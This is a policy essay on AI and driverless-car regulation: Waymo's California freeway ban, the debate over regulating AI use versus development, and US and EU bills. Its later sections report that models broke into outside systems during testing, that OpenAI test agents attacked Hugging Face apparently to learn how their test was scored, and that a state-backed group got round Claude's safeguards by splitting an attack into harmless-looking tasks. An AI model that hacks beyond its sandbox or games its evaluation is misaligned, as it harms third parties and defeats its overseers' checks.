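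Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, tested on freeways for years before it first offered driverless freeway rides to the public on 12 November 2025. It lost permission to offer these rides in California on 11 November 2026.

NHTSA counted 13 cases of Waymo cars entering construction zones in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). Some had driven past signs saying the ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. After incidents on 18 May, the California DMV imposed restrictions. Waymo paused freeway rides, issued a recall in June to update the software, and resumed the rides later in the year.

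The fix did not prevent further incidents. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the next day another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it. The DMV removed freeways from Waymo's permit on 11 November and announced the change on 17 November. Its spokesman told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* that the repeated incursions put construction workers at risk and had continued despite the earlier restrictions.

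The DMV responded to the hazard six days after the first of the November incidents, although nobody had been hurt and Waymo said there had been no collisions. By contrast, it suspended Cruise only after a serious injury.

Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets too, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It says it is still testing on freeways with a specialist in the driver's seat. On 20 November it announced two recalls, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to obey people directing traffic. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), and one of them had no fix at the end of the month. California's rules let the DMV immediately suspend any car with an open recall on its driving system. It could in principle have stopped Waymo's whole Californian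 fleet, but it has left the city service running.

Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complicated conditions before they can return to the freeways, according to Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. The DMV has set no date for their return.

### Do Waymo's cars crash less than people?

Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Potter adds the company's figure for serious crashes, a 95% reduction. Nobody assigned trips at random to people and machines, so both figures depend on how Waymo estimated the human crash rate. Its researchers have published the method:

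1. They take police records of crashes in the counties where Waymo operates, and keep only ordinary passenger vehicles on comparable roads.
2. They divide the crashes by the miles that people drove there, which governments estimate from traffic counts.
3. They raise the result to allow for crashes that nobody reported. A federal study put the unreported share of injury crashes at about a third.
4. They weight the result by where Waymo's cars drive. If half of their miles are in a district with six injury crashes per million miles and half in one with two, the benchmark is four, whatever the average for the city.

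The Waymo side of the comparison includes all crashes with a reported injury, whoever was at fault. That includes crashes like the one in January 2025 in which a speeding driver in San Francisco ran into a row of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car.

The third step is the easiest to dispute, because it raises the benchmark for human drivers by a factor of about 1.5. Without it, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. For Waymo's cars to be no safer than people, the benchmark would have to be more than five times too high, which is hard to believe. A study that compared insurance claims instead of police records found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, though Waymo staff also worked on this one, with the insurer Swiss Re.

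A better criticism is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. Koopman has also long argued that there is too little evidence to determine the risk of death. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers. That distance is about three divided by the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo has only just driven that far, and some of its cars have been in fatal crashes, so it needs to drive farther.

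Injury counts also leave out dangerous driving that hurts nobody. Waymo's cars have failed to yield to school buses in Austin, and the three cars in the Burlingame roadworks would not have added to the injury figures. By June 2026, Waymo had offered public freeway service for less than eight months, with a pause in the middle, so most of the 270 million miles must have been on city streets. Waymo's cars can be much safer than human drivers overall and still be dangerous around freeway roadworks, so a permit that separates road types is useful.

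Barring Waymo from freeways could endanger passengers who now travel with a human driver instead, since that may be riskier. Nobody has published a freeway comparison good enough to show whether any added risk to them outweighs the danger to construction workers.

### Why this rule is easy to enforce

The DMV has few companies to monitor. The California State Assembly counted 36 with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one, and described Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit. By contrast, Danish officials monitor thousands of pig farms, and American radio inspectors had to search Puerto Rican hilltops for individual transmitters.

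The cars are also easy to identify. A company must list each test car's number plate and software version, and bystanders can easily spot a car with sensors on its roof and film its mistakes. A public video is enough for the DMV to demand an explanation. When it suspects a breach, it can ask for logs of what the car sensed and did, which no inspector could get from a human driver.

Compliance is also simple. Each driver decides whether to obey a new speed limit, but Waymo can take all its cars off the freeway with one instruction. Because the cars all run the same software, they can also make the same mistake, as three of them did at Burlingame.

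These advantages depend on companies owning and running the cars themselves. If thousands of people owned driverless cars and could alter the software, the DMV would face a problem more like the FCC's with routers. California's rules already provide for private ownership, and require manufacturers to stop privately owned cars from driving themselves until they have the latest safety updates.

### Cities, states and Congress

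Cities in California have to deal with stalled cars and blocked fire engines, but they can't refuse a driverless service. A company only has to tell them which roads its cars will use, and when. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had logged 55 cases that year of robotaxis getting in its way. That month, the California Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for rides across the city at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet. A state bill to give cities their own powers over driverless services failed in 2024.

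The 2026 rules address part of the complaint. Emergency officials can now send a message marking off an area, and the company must direct its cars to leave or avoid that area within two minutes. The company must also answer officials' calls within 30 seconds. Full local control would be hard to run, because a ride from San Francisco to San Jose passes through more than a dozen cities, and each could set different hours or speeds. The case is stronger for giving cities a formal say in the DMV's decisions, since they saw the trouble with Cruise before the state acted.

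Companies make the same objection about states. The industry's trade group welcomed California's new rules (Zhou, 2026, *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*), but operators have lobbied for years for a single national standard. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have preempted state rules on how driverless cars perform, but it died in the Senate. Traditionally, the federal government regulates vehicles and the states license drivers. A driverless car's software is both a vehicle part and the driver, so each level of government has a reasonable claim to regulate it.

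The freeway case favours keeping the states' power, at least for now. The June recall, the main federal remedy, changed the software in every Waymo car in the country, but the cars were entering closed lanes again by November. California's order stopped driverless freeway rides in the state at once, and Waymo then paused them elsewhere itself. A national law could work as well, but only if it required a permit that NHTSA could withdraw just as quickly.

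## Laws that restrict AI's use and leave its development alone

In June 2026 two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed dividing AI law between the federal government and the states, roughly as American law does for cars and their drivers. Their draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years and left states free to regulate how people use the models. Investors and programmers had argued for years that governments should regulate the use of AI rather than its development. Opponents of this approach reply that only the company that trained a model can correct some of its faults.

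### The argument for regulating use

Perault, writing for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that governments should properly enforce existing laws and add new ones where those leave a gap. Fraud, discrimination and unfair business practices are already illegal whether or not the offender uses AI. Perault objects that rules on development impose costs before anyone has been harmed, and that a start-up with ten employees may not be able to hire lawyers as Google can. The argument suits a firm that invests in start-ups, but fixed compliance costs are harder for small companies to bear.

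Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that proposals to license the most advanced models would concentrate power. Howard reasoned that the maker of a general-purpose model, like the maker of a computer or a pen, cannot know what people will do with it. A developer that had to guarantee safety could therefore comply only by keeping the full model to itself and selling limited products based on it. The few companies and governments with full access would then be far more powerful than everyone else. Howard wanted governments to regulate applications instead of licensing models.

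That is a good objection to a law that demands a guarantee. It is weaker against a law that requires a developer to test a model and publish the results, since the developer can do both and still release the model.

*Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use* (2026), an article in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering society's magazine, gives a more practical version of the argument. Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, so a licensing scheme would mainly bind companies that obey the law anyway. The article proposes duties that grow with the risk of the use. A chatbot for casual conversation would need little more than a notice that it is a machine. A company that used AI to screen job applicants would have to assess the risks and keep a person involved, and a hospital's diagnostic tool would need testing before anyone relied on it. Governments could enforce these duties through app stores,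 cloud companies, payment firms and insurers, which are much easier to find than individual users.

The article firmly supports use rules but makes an exception for tools with hardly any legitimate use. It would ban tools whose main purpose is illegal, much as the United States bans the sale of radio jammers. It would also restrict the most dangerous functions to licensed facilities and verified operators, which is another capability rule.

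### Who has to comply

A rule on the use of AI can burden far more people than a rule on models, as Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Only a few companies build the most capable models, but almost any employer, bank, school or clinic may use one. If a rule on models cost each of ten developers $5 million a year, the total would be $50 million a year. If a rule on use cost each of 100,000 deployers only $5,000 a year, the total would be $500 million.

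Colorado's experience fits this criticism. Its AI Act of 2024 required businesses that used AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or housing, to run a risk-management programme, assess the effects of their systems and notify the people concerned. Businesses objected to the cost. Legislators postponed the law in 2025 and replaced it with a narrower one in 2026, before the original took effect.

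Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that governments can regulate models well one at a time. Legislators usually identify powerful models by the computing power used to train them. That measure has become less reliable because newer models gain much of their ability from extra computation while they answer a question. Some of the danger also depends on the company rather than any particular model, for example on how well the company protects its models' weights from theft and what it lets unreleased models do on its own computers.

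They would therefore regulate the developer as a company, and identify it by how much it spends on AI research. They suggest, for example, a threshold of $1 billion a year. That would exempt the start-ups Perault worries about. It would also miss a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model, although they could reply that a threshold based on computing power would too.

### Models, uses and conduct

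People who say they want to regulate use often disagree about how much law that involves. Ball has a helpful way to separate them, which divides AI rules into those on models, those on uses and those on conduct. Take a bank whose software turns down too many Black applicants for mortgages:

- A model rule would require the developer to test the underlying model for bias before releasing it.
- A use rule, in Ball's narrow sense, would apply to AI in lending and might require the bank to file a yearly assessment of its software.
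- A conduct rule would forbid the bank to discriminate, whether the decision came from software or a loan officer.

Ball generally prefers conduct rules because they already exist, do not need rewriting whenever the technology changes, and do not require paperwork from a bank that treats its customers fairly. Most of Perault's examples, such as laws against fraud, are conduct rules. The Colorado law was a use rule in Ball's sense and produced the burden Perault wants to avoid.

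Conduct rules, like New York's noise limits, depend on somebody detecting the harm and proving who caused it. This is hard for rejected applicants, who see the decision but not how it was made. The yearly assessment is expensive for honest banks, but it gives a regulator something to inspect.

### Where the draft Act drew the line

Section 121 of the Great American AI Act would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of" an AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft defined development as anything a developer does or directs before the model's deployment. According to the official *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states could still have enforced laws on AI use or deployment, laws of general application, and common-law remedies, meaning the judge-made rules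 that let people sue over negligence, for example.

This was much narrower than the ten-year moratorium Congress considered in 2025, which would have covered state limits on AI systems and automated decisions as well as on models. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Like the 1990 airport noise Act, the new draft offered a national rule in return for the lost local powers. It would have required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and hire licensed auditors.

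Everything therefore depended on the moment of deployment. Existing state laws show how difficult that line would have been to apply.

#### Training data

A California law in force since January 2026, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contained copyrighted works or personal information. The duty arises at deployment, when a developer offers a system to Californians, and the law does not tell anyone how to train a model. Its supporters could therefore argue that it regulates what companies tell the public about a product.

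The opposing argument is probably stronger. The law binds only developers, who must disclose what they did before deployment. Both the Future of Privacy Forum and DLA Piper thought the draft could override California's law on the most advanced models, which also works largely through disclosure. If a duty to publish a safety plan counts as regulating development, a duty to publish a description of the training data probably does too.

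#### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are AI systems that people talk to as they would to a friend or partner. California's first law on them, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be children to take a break. A second law, SB 1119, followed in September. It adds parental controls and outside audits of child safety, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

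An operator can do most of this without retraining the model. A separate program can scan the conversation for signs of a crisis and show a helpline number, and a timer can trigger the reminders. These duties would have survived Section 121. DLA Piper expected the draft to leave laws on companion bots in place.

A law that prohibited chatbots "capable of" encouraging suicide would have had the same purpose but a much weaker case for surviving, because complying might have required an operator to change the model itself before release. The Future of Privacy Forum also distinguishes laws about how companies offer a chatbot from laws that require changes to its training or design. Legislators could often have kept a rule by regulating the operator's conduct instead of the model's properties.

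#### Therapy

Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. Only licensed professionals may provide therapy there, and they may not leave treatment decisions or therapeutic conversations to AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and, with the patient's consent, some note-taking. The state can fine offenders up to $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar law the same year. Lau and colleagues report that California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill in September 2026 that would have limited employers' ability to replace mental health workers with AI.

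The Illinois ban is a use rule that places no limits on how anyone trains a model, and Section 121 would not have affected it. Livestock regulators would recognise the difficulty that the same product can serve both the banned purpose and a legal one. A company may not sell an AI therapist in Illinois, but a resident can still discuss depression with a general chatbot for hours. The ban stops companies from presenting a chatbot as a substitute for treatment, but it probably does much less to stop people from using one that way.

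### Faults that only the developer can correct

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours stricter AI laws, attacked the draft's central distinction in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights*. ARI argues that although people notice a harm when they use a system, the cause often lies in how the developer trained the model. Because a deployer that rents access to a model over the internet cannot see the training data or alter the weights, ARI says, a state that may regulate only deployment would be giving orders to a company that cannot carry them out.

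ARI also says that most biased software comes from developers who did not intend any bias, so a victim cannot prove intent and has to show how the system came to treat people differently. The only records that could show this, according to ARI, belong to the developer.

The argument about evidence is the stronger of the two. A state that could not require developers to keep or disclose those records would have trouble enforcing even the use laws the draft preserved. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, but only after somebody has sued and only if the documents exist.

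Operators as well as developers can address a model's problems. ARI says that all the core safety work happens in development, but operators can block certain requests, check a model's answers with a second program or require a person to approve a decision. California's No Robo Bosses Act, which Lau and colleagues describe, prohibits employers from leaving discipline and firing decisions to AI alone. An employer can comply without knowing how the software works. ARI had suggested that the alternative to regulating development was to stop employers from using AI at all, which it called blunt and unlikely. The act, which Newsom signed, restricts employers' use of AI without banning it.

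Many of the best-known AI companies both develop and deploy their models. If California fined OpenAI under a deployment law because ChatGPT had harmed a child, the company would have both a reason to retrain the model and the ability to do it. ARI's objection therefore applies best when the developer and deployer are different companies, as when a small firm builds a hiring tool on a model it rents.

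Obernolte and Trahan argued that development needs a national rule because companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty. "Protections that depend on your zip code are not enough," they wrote in the article that accompanied the draft, quoted by DLA Piper. A state rule on training reaches beyond the state, since a developer will not normally train one model for California and another for Texas, while a state rule on use affects only what happens within the state's borders.

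Their answer is less convincing on civil rights and child safety. The draft would have suspended state rules on AI development on every subject, but its federal duties covered only *catastrophic risk*, meaning events that kill many people or cause enormous damage. A state that wanted developers to test for racial bias before release would have had to wait three years, with no equivalent federal test in the meantime. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours.

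### State laws on the most advanced models

Section 121 would have most affected the laws that California, New York and Illinois wrote for *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models. Each law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, a proxy for capability, and the strictest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The laws let developers decide how to make a model safe, but require them to publish a plan for dealing with catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents.

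California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026, and in June DLA Piper expected the governor to sign it soon. The Future of Privacy Forum compared all three with the federal draft:

| | California | New York | Illinois | Federal draft |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deadline to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
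| Outside audits | No | No | Yes | Yes, every six months |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per violation per day |

California and the federal draft shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, once accepted much of the case for regulating use. In September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and be able to shut a model down. He objected that it judged models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by size. The main difference is that SB 53 relies on disclosure, so the developer of a harmless model has to do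 some paperwork, whereas SB 1047 could have exposed that developer to heavy liability.

After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice. Their 2025 report stressed that developers know far more about their models than the public or the government does, and it recommended disclosure as a remedy. The same imbalance explains why legislators found use rules insufficient in this case. They wanted a warning before anyone misused a model in a way that could kill dozens of people, and only the developer could give it.

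Some harms also occur before an AI system has any users. In September 2026 AI companies disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, in some cases during testing. According to Lau and colleagues, the systems that OpenAI's models reached included American and Australian government websites. The draft's definition of development includes tests before release, so no state could have passed an AI law on how companies run them. Ordinary laws against hacking would still have applied, but prosecutors would have had to work out how to apply them to an intrusion that no employee had intended.

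### Where the bills stand

The Great American AI Act never became a formal bill in its original form. On 23 July 2026 Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, a stand-alone bill drawn from the draft's part on advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*).

The new bill's preemption clause is narrower, covering only AI developers' duties to disclose catastrophic risks, hire outside auditors and report incidents. States would keep their power over how deployers and users apply AI, according to PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, and could still protect minors and consumers. California's training-data law would probably be safe because it deals with copyright and privacy rather than catastrophic risk. Much of ARI's objection about children and civil rights would no longer apply, but the clause could still preempt the frontier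 laws in the three states.

The federal bill H.R. 9925 goes further than disclosure. It began as a way to stop states from regulating AI development, but it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill defines such a risk as one that could kill more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property.

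The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

The rival Senate bill comes from the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune, the majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms, based on a Reuters report. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a *duty of care*, a legal obligation to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. The bill would also override state AI laws. Nobody had published the text by mid-September, so it was unclear whether state laws on AI's use would survive. Reuters' *US Senators Mull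 Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to ask companies for proof that they were taking reasonable steps.

The talks had already run into disagreements over how far to go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*). Thune himself wondered whether the bill would get "any traction" (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could regulate themselves. Later that month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

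The main dispute is still whether a federal law should override state laws (preemption). Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding them if the federal standard is weak, and published her own framework in October. Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, replied for the libertarian Cato Institute that a federal law would help only if it replaced the state ones, because a patchwork of state laws is costly and confusing.

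In March, the White House asked Congress to pass a national framework by the end of 2026. Any bill still pending will lapse in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects this could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight without ending the differences between states.

### The European Union regulates both

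The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, regulated AI almost entirely by its use. It sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, banned a few purposes and set conditions for others it considered high-risk. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating. It had no single intended purpose, so the model behind it did not fit this system. A company that built a hiring tool on such a model would also have been responsible for the tool without knowing how the developer had trained the model. Legislators therefore added duties for the developers of general-purpose models before passing the Act in 2024.

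The Act now has three main parts:

- *Prohibited practices* include social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police.
- *High-risk uses* include AI in hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. The company that supplies the system must manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. The deployer must follow the instructions and monitor the results.
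- *General-purpose models* carry duties of their own. Developers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a *systemic risk*, and the developer must also test it for dangerous behaviour, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

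Even the high-risk rules only partly regulate use. An AI system's purpose determines whether they apply, but the supplier must do most of the work before the product goes on sale, as with a car that needs official approval. Section 121 would have divided such a law in two.

In 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed the high-risk rules, which had been due to start that August, because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The timetable is now:

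| Date | What starts to apply |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models; fines for prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | A new ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
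| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery |

The rules on models, which legislators added late, will have been in force for more than two years before the high-risk rules, the core of the original plan, take effect. One reason is that questions such as what counts as good data need a separate answer for each high-risk use, such as hiring. Because there are so few model developers, the Commission could settle most of its expectations of them in a single code of practice. The delay supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's view that use rules are not automatically the lighter option.

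There has been little enforcement of the Act to judge yet. The Commission could not fine a model developer until August 2026, and fines for prohibited practices, which can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, have been available for just over a year. Regulators have so far made more use of older laws. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, €5 million in 2025 for breaching privacy law. In January 2026, after users of the social network X had its chatbot Grok produce sexualised images of real people, the Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. Both cases relied on duties that companies owed whether or not they used AI, the approach Perault and Ball recommend. But the EU also decided that it needed the new ban on such images, which covers both people who misuse an image generator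 and companies that supply one without reasonable safeguards.

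## Which AI harms a use rule can reach

A use rule needs somebody to obey it and an enforcer who can tell whether they did. Because enforcement usually comes after a breach, the rule also works better when the damage is reversible. These conditions hold fairly well when a hospital uses software to rank its patients, but almost none of them hold when a test goes wrong on a developer's own computers.

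### An organisation that uses AI on people

When an employer screens applicants with AI, a regulator knows who has to comply. The employer is easy to find, is already legally responsible for discrimination, and has records of who applied, how the software scored them and who was hired. An applicant sees only one rejection, but an official with those records can look for a pattern without examining the model. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the software passes 300 of the men and 150 of the women. The women's pass rate is half the men's. Under a rule of thumb that American agencies adopted in 1978, a rate below four-fifths of the men's was evidence of possible discrimination.

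The same method works in health care. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues published a study in *Science* of software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted what each patient would cost, as a proxy for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, so the software rated the Black patients as healthier. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of the places from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers found the fault in one hospital's records, and the manufacturer then worked with them on a version that predicted illness as well as cost. Because a deployer's records exposed the fault, the case partly answers the objection by Americans for Responsible Innovation that rules on deployers cannot reach faults that developers have to correct.

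Much of this harm is reversible. An employer can reconsider an applicant or pay compensation, although a patient who missed treatment may not recover.

Even so, enforcement has been poor. Since July 2023 New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Researchers who checked 391 employers found 18 published audits. The compliance rate can't be calculated from this, because many of the others may not have used a tool that the law covers, and employers largely decide that for themselves. Better evidence comes from a state audit in December 2025, which found at least 17 potential breaches among 32 companies where the city's enforcement agency had found one. The agency had waited for complaints and received two in two years, probably because applicants rarely know that software rejected them.

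### Many users of one hosted model

A hosted model may have hundreds of millions of users. A government is unlikely to be able to monitor them all, but the provider can, because every request passes through its computers. Its *usage policy*, the terms that customers accept, prohibits purposes such as fraud, hacking and making weapons. This is a use rule set by a private company, since it limits what people do with the model while the model stays on sale.

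Providers enforce these policies in stages. Software screens requests and blocks some, staff investigate suspicious accounts, and the company closes accounts that break the rules. It may also warn victims or the police. None of this needs a court, so it can happen in minutes. But a banned user can open another account or go to another company, and the provider earns money from the customers it polices, as Dutch and Danish vets did when they sold antibiotics to farmers.

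In November 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them, with the AI doing 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had claimed to be security staff testing a client's defences, and had split the operation into tasks that looked harmless one at a time. Anthropic noticed in mid-September, closed the accounts over the following ten days and notified the organisations affected. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024 that broke its policies. Most were adding AI to methods they already used.

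These reports show that providers catch some serious misuse. They can't show what share of it providers catch, because nobody counts the misuse they miss. As with livestock antibiotics, enforcement also requires judging purpose. A security tester and a thief may type the same request, and the provider has to guess which one sent it.

Limiting who gets access avoids some of the guessing. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and offered it only to selected organisations that defend software. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic publication. A provider can tighten, widen or end this access at any time, so it can correct its mistakes about access more easily than most legislators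 can correct theirs.

#### When the customer is a government

A private rule depends on the provider being willing to lose the customer. Anthropic had a contract with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and insisted that the department not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose.

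Neither side gave way. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar protections. Anthropic sued in March, and later that month a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

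The department argued that elected officials and the law, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their equipment. That is a reasonable principle, and few people would want a software company to be able to veto a military operation. Anthropic replied that its models were too unreliable to control weapons alone, and that surveillance law had not kept up with what AI can infer from data the government can lawfully buy. Both sides can be right, which suggests that Congress should write these limits. A company that writes them into a contract can lose the contract, and the customer can buy a similar model from a competitor the same day.

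### Open-weight models

When people run a model on their own machines, no provider controls how they use it. A use rule can still be enforced against some of them. A bank that scores loan applicants with a downloaded model has the same customers, records and legal duties as a bank that rents one. Fraud and hacking are crimes whatever software the offender uses. A use rule is hard to enforce against people whom nobody can identify until after the harm, if at all.

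The safeguards that developers build into these models are weak. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, refused none of the hacking or hazardous biology tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic tested its successor, GLM-5.3, and got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's own model, Claude. Anthropic sells a competing product, but its result agrees with SaferAI's.

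According to the AI news site The Decoder, the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government, sees benefits in open release but regards the risk of misuse from it as irreversible.

It therefore matters how long each dangerous ability stays confined to hosted models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated this by finding the first day when a publicly available closed model had matched an open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests. Epoch AI, a research group, makes a similar comparison with its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, also for Epoch AI, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimate the lag for hacking ability alone.

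| Estimate | Ability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo (United States) | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best available since January | 4 months on average |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 (China) | 6 to 7 months |
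| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (China) | 4 to 7 months |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and that lag had grown by a day each day since. Raschka counts only closed models that the public could use, so the lag behind the developers' private models is longer. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, which suggests that the gap in hacking ability has narrowed.

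The Claude Mythos Preview case fits these estimates. About five months after Anthropic restricted the model, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, had similarly strong abilities to build attacks. The restriction therefore gave defenders roughly five months. They made some use of the time, but finding a vulnerability protects users only once they install the repair. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to produce working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders would gain more from a five-month lead if software makers delivered repairs faster.

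A government could go further and restrict the release of weights, which would be a capability rule. But the table shows that the best American open-weight model is almost three months behind the best Chinese one, so an American rule would take the weaker model off the market and leave the stronger one available worldwide. It would also deprive researchers and small companies of a tool they can inspect and adapt. Restricting release makes more sense if the countries whose companies publish the strongest models do it together, or if a new model has an ability that no downloadable model yet offers.

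Governments can also put duties on the intermediaries that remain, such as cloud companies that rent out computers and websites that distribute models. These duties work better against large operations than small ones. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the most advanced models within a year. A user can then run such a model at home and needs an intermediary only to download it.

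### Harm before release

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models, including an unreleased one, could hack. It ran them as *agents*, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, in environments that were supposed to be isolated. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents contacted one another and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR concluded that the attack mainly served to work out how the test was scored.

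No customer had asked for the attack and there was no deployer to regulate, so a rule could have bound only OpenAI. OpenAI was badly placed to enforce a rule on itself, since it says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intruders reached five customer datasets and that Hugging Face found no other customer material affected. That is modest damage for an attack of this size, but the same intrusion at a hospital could have done irreversible harm.

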